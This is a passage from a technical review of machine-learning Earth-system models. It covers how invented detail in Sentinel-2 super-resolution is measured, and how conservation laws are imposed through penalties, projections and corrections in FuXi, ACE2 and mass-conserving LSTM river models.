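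Measuring invented detail requires a real high-resolution image of the same place. Aybar, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution*, paired Sentinel-2 images with sharper ones taken on the same day, and corrected differences in position and brightness. They calculate how far the sharpened image is from the original, enlarged without added detail, and how far it is from the real high-resolution image. Both distances are divided by the distance between the original and the real image, giving a and b:

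- missing-detail score = a + b(1 − e^(−0.8H))
- improvement score = b + a(1 − e^(−0.8H))
- invented-detail score = e^(−0.4ab)

where H = a + b − 1. The lowest score decides the category. A perfect reconstruction has a = 1 and b = 0, so its improvement score is 0 and the other two are 1. A patch with a = b = 2 is far from both images. Its invented-detail score is 0.20 and the others are about 3.8, so it counts as invented. The constants 0.8 and 0.4 reflect the judgement of three remote-sensing experts, so the boundaries between the categories are partly a matter of opinion.

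Sarmad, Kampffmeyer and Salberg (2025) used this benchmark in *DiffFuSR* to compare three versions of their diffusion model with five other networks. The first results column gives the error after shrinking the image back, and the others give the share of the image in each category.

| Network | Reflectance error | Invented | Missing | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffFuSR, aerial photographs matched to Sentinel-2 colours | 0.0024 | 46% | 35% | 19% |
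| DiffFuSR, satellite images | 0.0026 | 39% | 42% | 18% |
| SuperImage | 0.0029 | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| OpenSR | 0.0031 | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| DiffFuSR, unmatched aerial photographs | 0.0038 | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| SR4RS | 0.0396 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Satlas | 0.0489 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Latent diffusion baseline | 0.0505 | 61% | 31% | 8% |

The shrinking test identifies the three networks that produce the most invented detail. It is almost useless for comparing the other five, because the network with the lowest reflectance error produced more than twice as much invented detail as SuperImage.

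These percentages depend on the benchmark's distance measure and the reference image. For the first network in the table, the invented share falls from 46% to 29% with a measure of similarity in meaning, and to 11% with one designed to match human vision. Aybar and colleagues found more invented detail for every network when the reference came from the VENµS satellite, probably because its images are blurrier than their nominal 5 m resolution implies.

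A method can also easily achieve a low share of invented detail by adding no detail. Retnanto et al. (2025), in *Beyond Pretty Pictures*, found that plain enlargement had the least invented detail but did worse than the networks on nearly every other measure. The invented-detail score poorly predicted which images were useful for mapping land cover.

### Looking for invented detail without a reference

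High-resolution reference images are often unavailable. For Sentinel-5P, which measures air pollution, *Self-Supervised Super-Resolution for Sentinel-5P Hyperspectral Images* (2026) scores images that lack a reference on sharpness and on agreement with the original measurement. A network could score well on both by adding false, sharp detail that averages out at the original resolution.

DiffFuSR has a related weakness. It first sharpens the red, green and blue bands, then uses them to guide the sharpening of the others, including 60 m bands in which each pixel becomes 576. If the first step adds a road that isn't there, the road could spread to the other bands, where it would look like independent evidence that the road exists.

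Another option is to run a diffusion model repeatedly and see where its outputs differ. *Trustworthy Super-Resolution of Multispectral Sentinel-2 Imagery With Latent Diffusion* (Donike, Aybar and colleagues, 2025) uses the variation among these outputs as an uncertainty map. According to ESA, the variation is largest around houses and fine field lines, where the model is most likely to invent detail. ESA also says that producing the map takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as generating a single image.

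Agreement among the outputs is weaker evidence. Iagaru and colleagues trained a network to sharpen blurred, noisy images of handwritten digits, and it turned a 4 into a 9. Once blurred, the two digits differed by less than the allowed noise, so the 9 passed the shrinking test. When they blurred the 9 again and added noise in 50 different ways, every output from the network was closer to the 9 than to the original 4.

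They also searched directly for alternatives by cutting 179 pairs of coarse and sharp images into more than 160,000 small patches and looking for sharp patches that differed from one another but gave nearly the same coarse patch. This search shows how much detail the coarse image leaves undetermined, regardless of the network. Donike's diffusion model had errors close to the theoretical minimum on these patches, apparently because its output was not very sharp and lay near the middle of the possibilities.

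To check a particular building, an analyst can try to remove it from the sharpened image without changing the coarse one. In one of Iagaru and colleagues' examples, an analyst could replace buildings in good condition with damaged ones, so the sharpened image was not evidence of their condition. In another, removing a group of houses left an unrealistic blur. The coarse pixels therefore contained evidence of those houses, and an analyst could trust that something like them was there.

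### What each check can rule out

| Check | What a clear failure rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forward check | That the retrieved state, the forward model and the assumed noise are all correct | A different surface or rock model with the same signal |
| Basin budget | That every product is right to within its stated uncertainty | Errors that cancel, and water in the wrong part of the basin |
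| Averaging back | That the sharpened image keeps the measured reflectance | Invented detail that averages out within the original pixels |

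## Building conservation laws into weather models

The physical checks described so far detect violations of physical laws only after a model has produced its output. Developers can also build these laws into the model by penalizing violations during training, correcting the output, or including a solver for the physical equations. Most learned weather models use none of these methods. One reason, according to *WIND* (2026), is that the ERA5 data these models train on do not strictly conserve mass and energy either.

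### Penalties, corrections and solvers

A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss. The developer chooses a weight λ and adds λ times the squared budget residual to the ordinary error. Suppose the ordinary error is the squared distance between the network's total and a value that misses the law by 5 units. The combined loss is then lowest at a miss of 5/(1 + λ), so a weight of 9 leaves a miss of 0.5 units and a weight of 99 leaves 0.05. No finite weight removes the miss entirely, and a very large one gives accuracy almost no influence on training. The penalty applies only during training, so it can't prevent violations in unfamiliar weather. Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, add that small violations can build up when one model's output feeds another.

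A hard constraint changes the output so that the law holds up to rounding error. The usual form is a projection, which moves the output to the nearest set of values that obeys the law. An exact formula gives the projection for linear laws, such as a fixed total. Nonlinear laws generally need a calculation that repeats until it converges.

Baez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, compared the two approaches on small networks that each solve one physical equation. The table shows two of their five tests, in which a total should stay fixed.

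| Test | Measure | No constraint | Penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | Error in the total | 2.10 | 0.40 | 0.00001 |
| | Error in the solution | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| | Training time | 2 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Substance carried by a flow, in two dimensions | Error in the total | 1.17 | 0.004 | 0.000005 |
| | Error in the solution | 1.6% | 16.8% | 8.0% |
| | Training time | 9 s | 268 s | 314 s |

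Projection was far better at conserving the total, but in the second test both constraints made the solution much less accurate. Projecting a finished output can't increase its squared error if the true state obeys the same linear law, because it removes only the part of the error that breaks the law. But training with the projection in place gives the network different parameters, which can be worse.

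A physical solver builds the conservation law into its calculation. One long-established kind calculates flows between neighbouring grid cells, so whatever leaves one cell enters the next and the total cannot change. NeuralGCM's solver for large-scale air flow is differentiable, so training can propagate forecast errors back through the physical equations to adjust the model's neural network.

The solver's conservation guarantee does not automatically cover the heat or water that a network adds at each step. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a solver that conserves air, water and energy even when such additions are switched on. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute NeuralGCM's near-zero drift to its solver, although their dry-air figure used ERA5's surface pressure.

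Solvers also need more computation because they must take short time steps to stay stable, whereas a purely learned model can advance six hours in one step. But a solver does not ensure stability over long periods. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) report in *ACE2* that about a third of NeuralGCM's simulations became unstable before reaching 30 years.

### Sharing out a residual

When estimates violate a conservation law, the law alone does not determine which of them to change. Suppose the estimates for a river basin are 100 mm of rain, 60 mm of evaporation, 30 mm of runoff and a 5 mm rise in stored water. The residual is 100 − 60 − 30 − 5 = 5 mm. Either lowering the rain or raising the runoff by 5 mm would close the budget.

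The answer depends on how uncertain each estimate is. Let x̂ᵢ be the estimates and σᵢ² the variances of their errors, which are independent and average zero. Let aᵢ be +1 for rain and −1 for the other terms, so that the residual is r = Σ aᵢx̂ᵢ. The best changes dᵢ minimize

Σ dᵢ² / σᵢ², subject to Σ aᵢ(x̂ᵢ + dᵢ) = 0

Dividing by the variance makes it cheap to change a poorly known term and expensive to change a well-known one. If the errors are normally distributed, the result is the set of balanced values that best explains the estimates. At the minimum, the slope of the first sum has to be proportional to the slope of the constraint, so dᵢ is proportional to aᵢσᵢ². Putting this into the constraint gives

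dᵢ = −aᵢ σᵢ² r / Σ σⱼ²

Each term therefore takes a share of the residual in proportion to its variance.

| Term | Estimate (mm) | Error variance (mm²) | Share of residual | Adjusted (mm) | With equal shares (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 100 | 100 | 43.7% | 97.8 | 98.75 |
| Evaporation | 60 | 100 | 43.7% | 62.2 | 61.25 |
| Runoff | 30 | 4 | 1.7% | 30.1 | 31.25 |
| Change in storage | 5 | 25 | 10.9% | 5.5 | 6.25 |

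The last column uses an unweighted projection, like the one Baez and colleagues use for a fixed total. It closes the budget equally well but shifts the runoff estimate, the best-measured term, by more than half its standard deviation.

The adjustment also reduces the uncertainty, because the law adds information. The variance of the rain decreases from 100 to 100 − 100²/229 ≈ 56 mm², so its standard deviation decreases from 10 to 7.5 mm.

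This adjustment requires correct variances. If the evaporation product comes from an overconfident network that outputs a variance of 4 instead of 100, the formula takes 3.8 mm off the rain and adds only 0.2 mm to the evaporation. It also gives the adjusted rain a standard deviation of 5.0 mm instead of the true 8.9 mm. The budget still closes exactly, so a physical check would not reveal the mistake. Analysts therefore need calibrated uncertainties before they can correct a budget properly, and they also need the correlations if the errors are related.

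*Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) builds this adjustment into a network that predicts a mean and a variance for each output. The method treats the law as a noisy measurement, which adds a tolerance t to the sum of the variances in the formula. The law holds exactly when t = 0, but a very large t leaves the predictions almost unchanged. In the basin example, the adjustment would remove half the residual if the tolerance were 229 mm². The network learns the tolerance during training, which could suit a reanalysis whose own budgets do not close.

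They tested the method on a simulated lithium-ion battery with one law for voltage and one for heat. The typical violation was more than 100 times smaller for voltage and more than 10,000 times smaller for heat than with an unconstrained network. The ranges became narrower while coverage stayed at 0.99. The learned tolerances are less convincing. On a logarithmic scale, the heat tolerance was −2 ± 1 before training and −1.99 ± 1.00 afterwards, so the data apparently provided almost no information about it. The method also ignores the correlations that the adjustment creates, so the budget would no longer close if an analyst drew the four basin terms independently from their adjusted distributions.

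### FuXi with and without conservation

Weather modellers have mostly used simpler corrections, which assign each residual entirely to one variable. In the formula above, this is equivalent to treating every other term as exact.

Sha and colleagues trained two versions of FuXi on ERA5 data for 1979–2018, on a 1-degree grid with 13 pressure levels. FuXi-base had no constraints, while FuXi-physics applied four corrections to every six-hour step in both training and use.

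| Order | What changes | What the correction enforces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative humidity, precipitation and similar values become zero | Physical bounds |
| 2 | Water in the air between the ground and the 600 hPa level | The same global mass of dry air as at the start |
| 3 | Precipitation, by one factor everywhere | Change in the air's water equals evaporation minus precipitation |
| 4 | Air temperature, at every point and level | Change in stored energy equals the net energy flowing in |

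If the network predicts an average of 0.72 mm of precipitation in six hours but the water budget allows only 0.69 mm, the third correction multiplies precipitation everywhere by 0.958. Dry places stay dry, and a storm with 50 mm of rain loses about 2 mm. The order of the corrections matters because each budget uses quantities that the earlier corrections have changed. The temperature correction comes last because the energy budget includes the latent heat of the water.

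The corrections require a network that predicts evaporation, precipitation and the energy flows at the ground and the top of the atmosphere, and many weather models do not predict all of these. They also lengthened each pass through the data in the main stage of training from about 50 to 60 minutes.

In forecasts for 2020 and 2021, the dry-air residual was 80–95% lower in FuXi-physics than in FuXi-base. Rounding error kept the dry-air residual above zero. The water residual was lower by a factor of at least a million, and the energy residual by a factor of about ten million.

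Precipitation forecasts improved most. Sha and colleagues scored them on whether they correctly classed each day as dry, light or heavy precipitation by local standards. FuXi-base scored about 20% worse than ECMWF's physics-based HRES one and two days ahead. FuXi-physics was only slightly worse than HRES up to day three and 5–7% better after that. It also mostly avoided the drizzle that FuXi-base often produced in dry places such as the South Pole and the coast of West Africa. For temperature, wind, pressure and humidity, FuXi-physics was more accurate than FuXi-base from about day four. The two versions lost the same amount of fine detail, so the lower errors did not come from extra blurring.

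### What the FuXi result supports

The experiment is good evidence that developers can impose these budgets without worsening a ten-day forecast, but weaker evidence that conservation caused the improvement.

Sha and colleagues report gains over HRES of about 5% for most variables and up to 10% for humidity. FuXi-base also beat HRES, so the gain from the corrections alone is smaller. *Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting*, a commentary on the study, nevertheless attributes an improvement of 5–10% to the corrections.

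The drizzle may have disappeared because of the first correction, which sets negative values to zero but does not conserve anything. Only FuXi-physics used it. The earlier version of AIFS also produced too much light rain, and Moldovan and colleagues found that building physical bounds into the network improved its forecasts. According to the commentary, this is because a forecast of −0.1 mm for a dry place pushes the network towards more rain during training, just as forecasting too little rain for a wet place does. If the last layer turns −0.1 into zero, the forecast for the dry place is correct and no longer pushes the network towards more rain.

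Sha and colleagues have a different explanation: excess drizzle makes the global total too high, the third correction then reduces real rain elsewhere, and the network learns from the resulting error to avoid drizzle. Both mechanisms could operate. A third version of FuXi with only the first correction would separate their effects, but the study did not include one.

The study also tests only one architecture and one pair of training set-ups, and chance can affect such results. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained four copies of a climate model that differed only in their random starting values, and one was much worse than the others at reproducing year-to-year temperature changes.

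The dry-air correction also holds total water constant, because Sha and colleagues count dry air between two fixed pressure levels. The third correction then makes global precipitation equal global evaporation in every step. The real atmosphere gains and loses water with the seasons, so a run of a year or more would lose that cycle, though the difference over ten days is probably small. Surface pressure could still drift, because no correction acts on it.

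Closing a global budget can also spread a local error. If the network overestimates evaporation over one ocean by enough to raise the global total by 4%, the corrections raise precipitation by about 4% everywhere. This closes the budget but leaves the evaporation error in place and adds errors where precipitation was correct.

Three global conservation laws can directly constrain only a tiny part of a forecast, because each FuXi output contains about 5 million numbers and the laws determine just three combinations of them. Any large gain must therefore come from better training or from preventing small errors from accumulating over many steps.

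### ACE2 and longer simulations

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a neural network that emulates the climate. It simulates the atmosphere for years or decades, so even small violations of conservation laws matter. It works in six-hour steps on a 1-degree grid, and users supply the sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide concentration.

ACE2's corrections resemble those in FuXi-physics, but it conserves dry air by adding the same amount to the surface pressure everywhere, without changing the water. This is physically better, though it still spreads local errors. If the network wrongly removes 1 hPa of air over a tenth of the globe, the global average falls by 0.1 hPa, so the correction adds 0.1 hPa everywhere. The affected region is still 0.9 hPa too low, and the rest of the world is now 0.1 hPa too high.

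ACE2 also closes the water budget of each column of air by setting the sideways transport of water to whatever makes the column balance, so checking that budget does not test the transport. ACE2 does not conserve energy.

Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran ACE2 for 1,000 simulated years without long-term drift in total water. To test the dry-air and moisture constraints, they used output from a physics-based climate model to train versions without them. In these versions, the global pressure of dry air varied by up to 0.2 hPa and the water budget was sometimes off by more than 0.2 mm a day. Adding the dry-air constraint reliably reduced the error in average surface pressure. The moisture constraint reduced the errors in average precipitation and evaporation in the versions shown, but not in every model they trained. The maps of where the climate was too wet or too dry did not change significantly.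 The comparison slightly favours the constraints, because the team chose the best of four constrained networks but only the best of two for each alternative.

The version trained on ERA5 shows that a network can satisfy a conservation law that its training data violate. ERA5's dry-air pressure varies by up to 4 hPa in the early decades, when there were fewer observations, yet this version still satisfied its budget constraints and underestimated average precipitation by only 0.05 mm a day, out of about 3 mm.

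Conservation does not ensure the right response to a changed climate. A water budget, for example, can close even if precipitation and evaporation both change by the same wrong amount. When Watt-Meyer and colleagues let the sea warm as it did historically but held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level, ACE2 lost much of the warming near the ground, even though that warming should mostly follow the sea's. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) reports that adding ACE2's dry-air and moisture constraints to the older ACE model was not enough to produce the right fast response to quadrupled carbon dioxide.

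A later version of ACE2 also conserves energy. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) explains that the team added this constraint partly because an earlier version clearly failed to conserve energy after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The correction adds the same constant to the temperature everywhere. The team switches it on only late in training, once the network predicts the terms of the energy budget well.

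### Corrections that hide a worsening network

Two of Sha's co-authors later led a study that found a serious side effect of the precipitation correction. In *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026) trained a climate emulator further with the same set-up as the FuXi study, in which the loss depends only on the corrected output. Over 18 passes through the data, the correction needed for precipitation grew from 2.4% to 24.1%. Global precipitation before correction went from 4.0% too low to 19.8% too low, but after correction it was never more than about 2% off, and the water budget closed exactly throughout.

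If the network doubles its precipitation everywhere, the correction factor halves, and the corrected map and the loss stay the same. Training therefore does not push the network's total toward a realistic value. This also limits Sha and colleagues' explanation for the reduced drizzle. The loss still penalizes a network that adds drizzle only to deserts, because that changes the pattern of rain, but it doesn't penalize one that overpredicts rain everywhere by the same factor.

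Chapman and colleagues stopped the drift by scoring the uncorrected precipitation and adding a penalty on its budget residual, while still correcting the final output. The correction needed fell below 1% within one pass through the data and stayed near zero for the next 64 passes. In four short runs that tested the two changes separately, either one prevented the drift. The best design in this case therefore combined a soft constraint (the penalty) with a hard one (the correction).

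The risk is that a large global factor cannot repair regional errors, and that the budget can no longer be used to detect them. The study does not show that the corrected forecasts got worse. ACE2 has the same limitation, although Chapman and colleagues do not claim that it drifted.

### Testing ACE2 with the correction switched off

In *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of ACE2 a little further, with or without its corrections, and tested them on four months of 1940. The table shows how much lower the forecast error was with the corrections, averaged over nine training runs.

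| Variable | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | 0.98% | 0.68% |
| Height of the 500 hPa surface | 4.80% | 0.87% |
| Precipitation | 2.62% | 0.00% |

The team also tried misplaced corrections, such as the real one shifted in longitude. The real corrections beat the shifted ones by only 0.92% for 500 hPa height at 24 hours, so most of the 4.80% gain did not depend on where the corrections were applied. This may be because a uniform change in surface pressure stays the same when shifted.

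Over longer forecasts, precipitation errors in three training runs were higher with the corrections, by 2.46% over ten days and 1.75% over 30 days. In the FuXi study, by contrast, the benefit lasted to day ten. However, Zhang and colleagues used root mean square error, which favours blurred rain, while the FuXi score penalizes false drizzle. Zhang and colleagues also made only a short adjustment to an already trained model, whose original training data included the 1940 weather.

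The corrections improved physical consistency much more clearly. In a separate test of three-day forecasts, they reduced the share of the globe with negative precipitation from 33% to zero. Without them, dry-air pressure drifted by up to 13 hPa, compared with 0.2 hPa in networks that Watt-Meyer and colleagues had trained without constraints from the start. The drift was probably larger because ACE2 was originally trained with the correction, which cancels any uniform error in pressure or rain.

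Zhang and colleagues then switched off the corrections in networks trained with them. After 24 hours, these networks had 60% larger precipitation errors than networks trained without corrections. The gap shrank to 7% after 72 hours, though the team had predicted it would widen. It then reversed, with errors 13% lower at ten days and 16% lower at 30 days. Only precipitation showed this reversal, and temperature and height errors were still larger at ten days.

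Scoring the uncorrected precipitation during training helped here too. At 72 hours, it turned a 4.9% disadvantage in the uncorrected forecasts into a 4.4% advantage, in all nine training runs. It also lowered the error of the corrected 24-hour forecasts by 0.7%. Developers who use hard constraints can therefore score the uncorrected output with little or no loss of accuracy in the final forecast, and they can record the size of each correction to check whether the underlying network is getting worse.

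## River-flow models and the cost of enforcing mass balance

FuXi and ACE2 predict both precipitation and evaporation, so a correction can adjust one of them to close the water budget. A river model takes its precipitation from a dataset, and its developers score its flow against a gauge. If either record is wrong, a model that conserves water may have to predict the wrong flow. Hydrologists therefore disagree about whether to make a network conserve water.

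### From memory cells to water stores

The Canadian river model is an ordinary LSTM. Each of its cells holds one number, which the network updates every day:

1. From the day's weather and the previous day's outputs, the network calculates three gates for each cell, all between 0 and 1: a forget gate f, an input gate i and an output gate o. It also calculates a proposed change g, between −1 and 1.
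2. Each cell keeps part of its old value and adds part of the proposed change: cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ.
3. Each cell outputs hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ), and a final layer combines the outputs into a flow.

These numbers have no physical units. A cell's value can be negative, and the network can predict more flow than the rain could supply.

In the mass-conserving LSTM (MC-LSTM), the cells hold millimetres of water. Li and Zhao (2024), in *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, write one day's calculation as

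mₜ = Rₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜxₜ

cₜ = (1 − oₜ)mₜ

hₜ = oₜmₜ

where x is the day's precipitation. The input gate i divides it among the cells in shares that add up to one. The matrix R moves stored water between cells without changing the total. The output gate o then releases a fraction of each cell's water, and the rest stays for the next day. Temperature and other weather data influence the gates but add no water.

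River flow is the sum of the releases from every cell except the first. Water released from the first cell never reaches the gauge and represents evaporation and other unmeasured losses. The invented example below has three cells and 10 mm of rain, with all values in millimetres.

| Cell | Stored yesterday | After moving water between cells | After adding rain | Released | Stored today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
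| 1 (losses) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 23 | 4.6 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 60 | 62 | 65 | 1.3 | 63.7 |
| **Total** | **84** | **84** | **94** | **8.9** | **85.1** |

The river gets 5.9 mm and 3.0 mm is lost. An MC-LSTM can lose any amount of water, but it can't gain any beyond the recorded precipitation.

### Beven's hypothesis

In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that conservation laws might put a river model at a disadvantage. The argument has four steps:

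1. Records of rain and river flow contain consistent errors, and some water enters or leaves a catchment unrecorded, for example through springs or human use.
2. The recorded water budget therefore does not close.
3. A model that has to close the budget must carry the error somewhere, either in its flow or in a term that nobody measures.
4. A model without this rule can learn the error, if it is consistent, and correct for it.

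If all four steps hold, they might explain why deep learning predicts river flow better than conceptual models, which represent a catchment as a few connected water stores.

Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls on a catchment in a year, half of it evaporates and half reaches the river, but the rainfall dataset records only 800 mm. A model that enforces mass balance and has the right evaporation predicts 300 mm of flow instead of 500 mm. It can get the flow right only by reducing evaporation to 300 mm. An MC-LSTM can do this because no data constrain its water losses. Over many years, enforcing mass balance forces an error in its total flow only where the river carries more water than the recorded precipitation.

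### Tests on American rivers

In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis on 530 US basins. They used two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ. In the east, Daymet totals tend to be higher than NLDAS totals in the wetter basins. They trained an LSTM and an MC-LSTM on all the basins together, and calibrated the conceptual model SAC-SMA separately for each basin. The training data covered 1999–2008, and the test data covered the preceding ten years.

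The table gives the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) and the median long-term bias, the average error in flow as a fraction of the flow's standard deviation. Mutual information measures how much knowing the predicted flow reduces uncertainty about the observed flow, and is calculated here with all basins pooled.

| Rainfall data | Measure | LSTM | MC-LSTM | SAC-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | NSE | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
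| | Long-term bias | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| | Mutual information | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| NLDAS | NSE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| | Long-term bias | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| | Mutual information | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing mass balance generally harms prediction but explains only a small part of deep learning's lead over the conceptual model. That part is small when measured by NSE, at 0.01 of a 0.12 gap with Daymet and none of the gap with NLDAS. Measured by mutual information, however, it is roughly 40% of the gap with either dataset.

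The evidence of harm is also mixed. The networks were compared on the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) too, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines correlation, bias and variability. With Daymet data, the LSTM did better in 323 basins and the MC-LSTM in 208. With NLDAS data, the MC-LSTM did better in 282 basins and the LSTM in 249.

With Daymet, SAC-SMA predicted too much flow across the eastern half of the country, which suggests that Daymet overestimates rain there. Both networks largely corrected for this, as expected from the fourth step of Beven's argument. The MC-LSTM did so while closing its mass budget, so closure alone can't explain SAC-SMA's excess flow. Both networks also had a higher NSE with Daymet than with NLDAS, so a biased dataset can evidently still contain more useful information about the river.

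Daymet appears to overestimate rainfall, and an MC-LSTM can send the excess to its loss cell. A dataset that underestimates rainfall would have been a harder test of the mass-balance constraint.

The evidence against the constraint was clearer for floods. In *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues trained models on years in which a river's highest flow was no rarer than a five-year flood, the size it exceeds about once in five years on average, then tested them on years with larger floods. Both networks still had better overall skill than SAC-SMA and the US National Water Model, but the MC-LSTM did worse than the LSTM, possibly because a rainfall dataset can miss part of a severe storm and an MC-LSTM can replace the missing water only from its stores. The experiment only partly tested extrapolation, because a flow that is extreme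 for one river may be ordinary for another in the training set.

### Short records and wetter years

An early test favoured the constraint. *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems* (Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of network on 447 American basins. The mass-conserving network had a smaller overall bias (−0.020 against −0.034) and underestimated the highest 2% of flows slightly less (14.7% against 15.7%), but its flows correlated less well with the observations. This is consistent with the later flood test, because the highest 2% of daily flows cover about seven days in an average year and are mostly not extreme floods. The mass-conserving network also had ordinary LSTM cells alongside its water stores to help set the gates.

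The strongest evidence for the constraint comes from rivers with short records. For each of 531 basins, Li and Zhao trained separate networks and a conceptual model, EXP-HYDRO, on 1 to 15 years of data. In another experiment, on 475 basins, they trained on six of the driest years and tested on wet years, then did the reverse. The table gives the median KGE.

| Training data | LSTM | MC-LSTM | EXP-HYDRO |
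|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.034 | 0.457 | 0.530 |
| 3 years | 0.493 | 0.580 | 0.605 |
| 6 years | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.626 |
| 15 years | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.631 |
| Six dry years, tested on wet years | 0.446 | 0.515 | 0.590 |
| Six wet years, tested on dry years | 0.538 | 0.576 | 0.489 |

With one year of data, the LSTM was almost useless and the MC-LSTM was fairly good. With 15 years, the difference disappeared. The mass-balance constraint also made training more repeatable. With one year of data, the typical standard deviation in KGE among ten networks with different random starts was 0.146 for the LSTM and 0.044 for the MC-LSTM.

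EXP-HYDRO, which has the most built-in physics, did best when moving from dry years to wet ones but worst in the other direction, so more physics is not always safer when conditions change. The test also used wet and dry years from a single 30-year period. A warmer climate would change how much water evaporates, and enforcing mass balance does not determine how water divides between evaporation and flow.

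A developer with a short record can also train on many rivers at once. Li and Zhao suggest that data from other basins can substitute for physical knowledge, which would explain why the mass-balance constraint helped so little in the study by Frame and colleagues.

A recent result from a snowy Colorado basin at the head of the North Platte River does not fit this pattern. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained on that basin alone, and the LSTM had an NSE of 0.73 and the MC-LSTM 0.68. When they trained on 532 basins, the LSTM scored 0.76 and the MC-LSTM 0.80, so the constraint helped only with the larger training set.

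The single-basin comparison is unfair because its MC-LSTM received only the last 60 days of weather and started with empty stores, while the LSTM received 180 days. In June, when melting snow feeds the river, the MC-LSTM's input did not include the snow that fell in January. The networks trained on many basins all received a full year of weather, but this is still a result for one river.

### Networks that work around the physics

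Some developers build in much more physics than a water budget. In a hybrid model, a neural network sets the parameters of a conceptual model, such as how fast a water store drains, and the conceptual model calculates the flow. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) tested whether the conceptual model limits what the network can do.

If the conceptual model is right, fixed parameters are enough and the network has little to do. If it is wrong, the network can compensate by changing the parameters from day to day. The team measured this activity by the entropy of the LSTM's outputs h over time:

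H = −∫ p(h) log p(h) dh

where p is the probability density of the values that the outputs take. A single output that spreads evenly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0, and one that stays between 0.4 and 0.5 has an entropy of −2.3. The less the outputs vary, the lower the entropy. An ordinary LSTM with the same number of cells provides the baseline. If the hybrid's entropy is higher, the team takes this as a sign that the conceptual part made the network's task harder.

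The first test used an artificial river with one store, where flow is S^1.2/24 and S is the stored water. When the hybrid contained that equation, the network found the right parameter values and kept them nearly constant. When the hybrid wrongly made flow proportional to storage, the network kept changing the drainage parameter between high and low flows. Both hybrids fitted the flow almost perfectly, so comparing their accuracy could not identify which one had the right physics.

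The main test covered 671 British basins and three conceptual models. SHM is a standard design with several stores, and Bucket has only one. The third, Nonsense, is designed to send rain through the stores in the wrong order, starting with the slow groundwater store and ending with the soil.

| Conceptual part | Median NSE, fixed parameters | Median NSE, parameters set by network | Median entropy |
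|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LSTM) | – | 0.865 | −151 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 | −111 |
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 | −113 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 | −128 |

None of the hybrids beat the ordinary LSTM, and the crude Bucket model did better than the realistic SHM. The ordinary LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of basins. SHM, the model a hydrologist would choose, had the lowest in only eight basins.

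In one basin, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues traced how the network bypassed the Nonsense model's structure. It held the water in the groundwater store nearly constant, so the store had almost no effect. It also kept the soil store's capacity close to the amount of water already there, so any new water overflowed at once. The result behaved like a single store with a delay. In the same basin, the network also stopped using SHM's groundwater store. The "groundwater" in either hybrid would therefore have been a misleading estimate of real groundwater. In a 2026 conference summary, *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues call claims of interpretability based on the prescribed structure "risky at best".

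This is persuasive evidence about the arrangement of stores, but weaker evidence about conservation of mass, because the network changed how fast water moved through the stores while the equations still accounted for the water. Low entropy also doesn't prove that a model's physics is good. Nonsense had the lowest median entropy of the three hybrids, apparently because it was the easiest for the network to adapt into something useful. The hybrids' networks also had to produce several parameters instead of one flow, which may explain some of their extra activity.

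### A wrong boundary or a wrong law

None of these studies casts doubt on conservation of mass. Besides enforcing this law, an MC-LSTM assumes that recorded precipitation is the only water entering the catchment. If groundwater seeps in from the next valley, the law still holds, but the modeller has drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place. Frame and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that a fixed catchment may be the wrong unit for a theory of river flow.

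A relaxed version of the MC-LSTM addresses the problem by letting the network add or remove water. In networks that Wang and colleagues trained on 532 basins, this change raised the NSE for the Colorado river from 0.80 to 0.85 and cut the overestimate of total flow from 17% to 10%.

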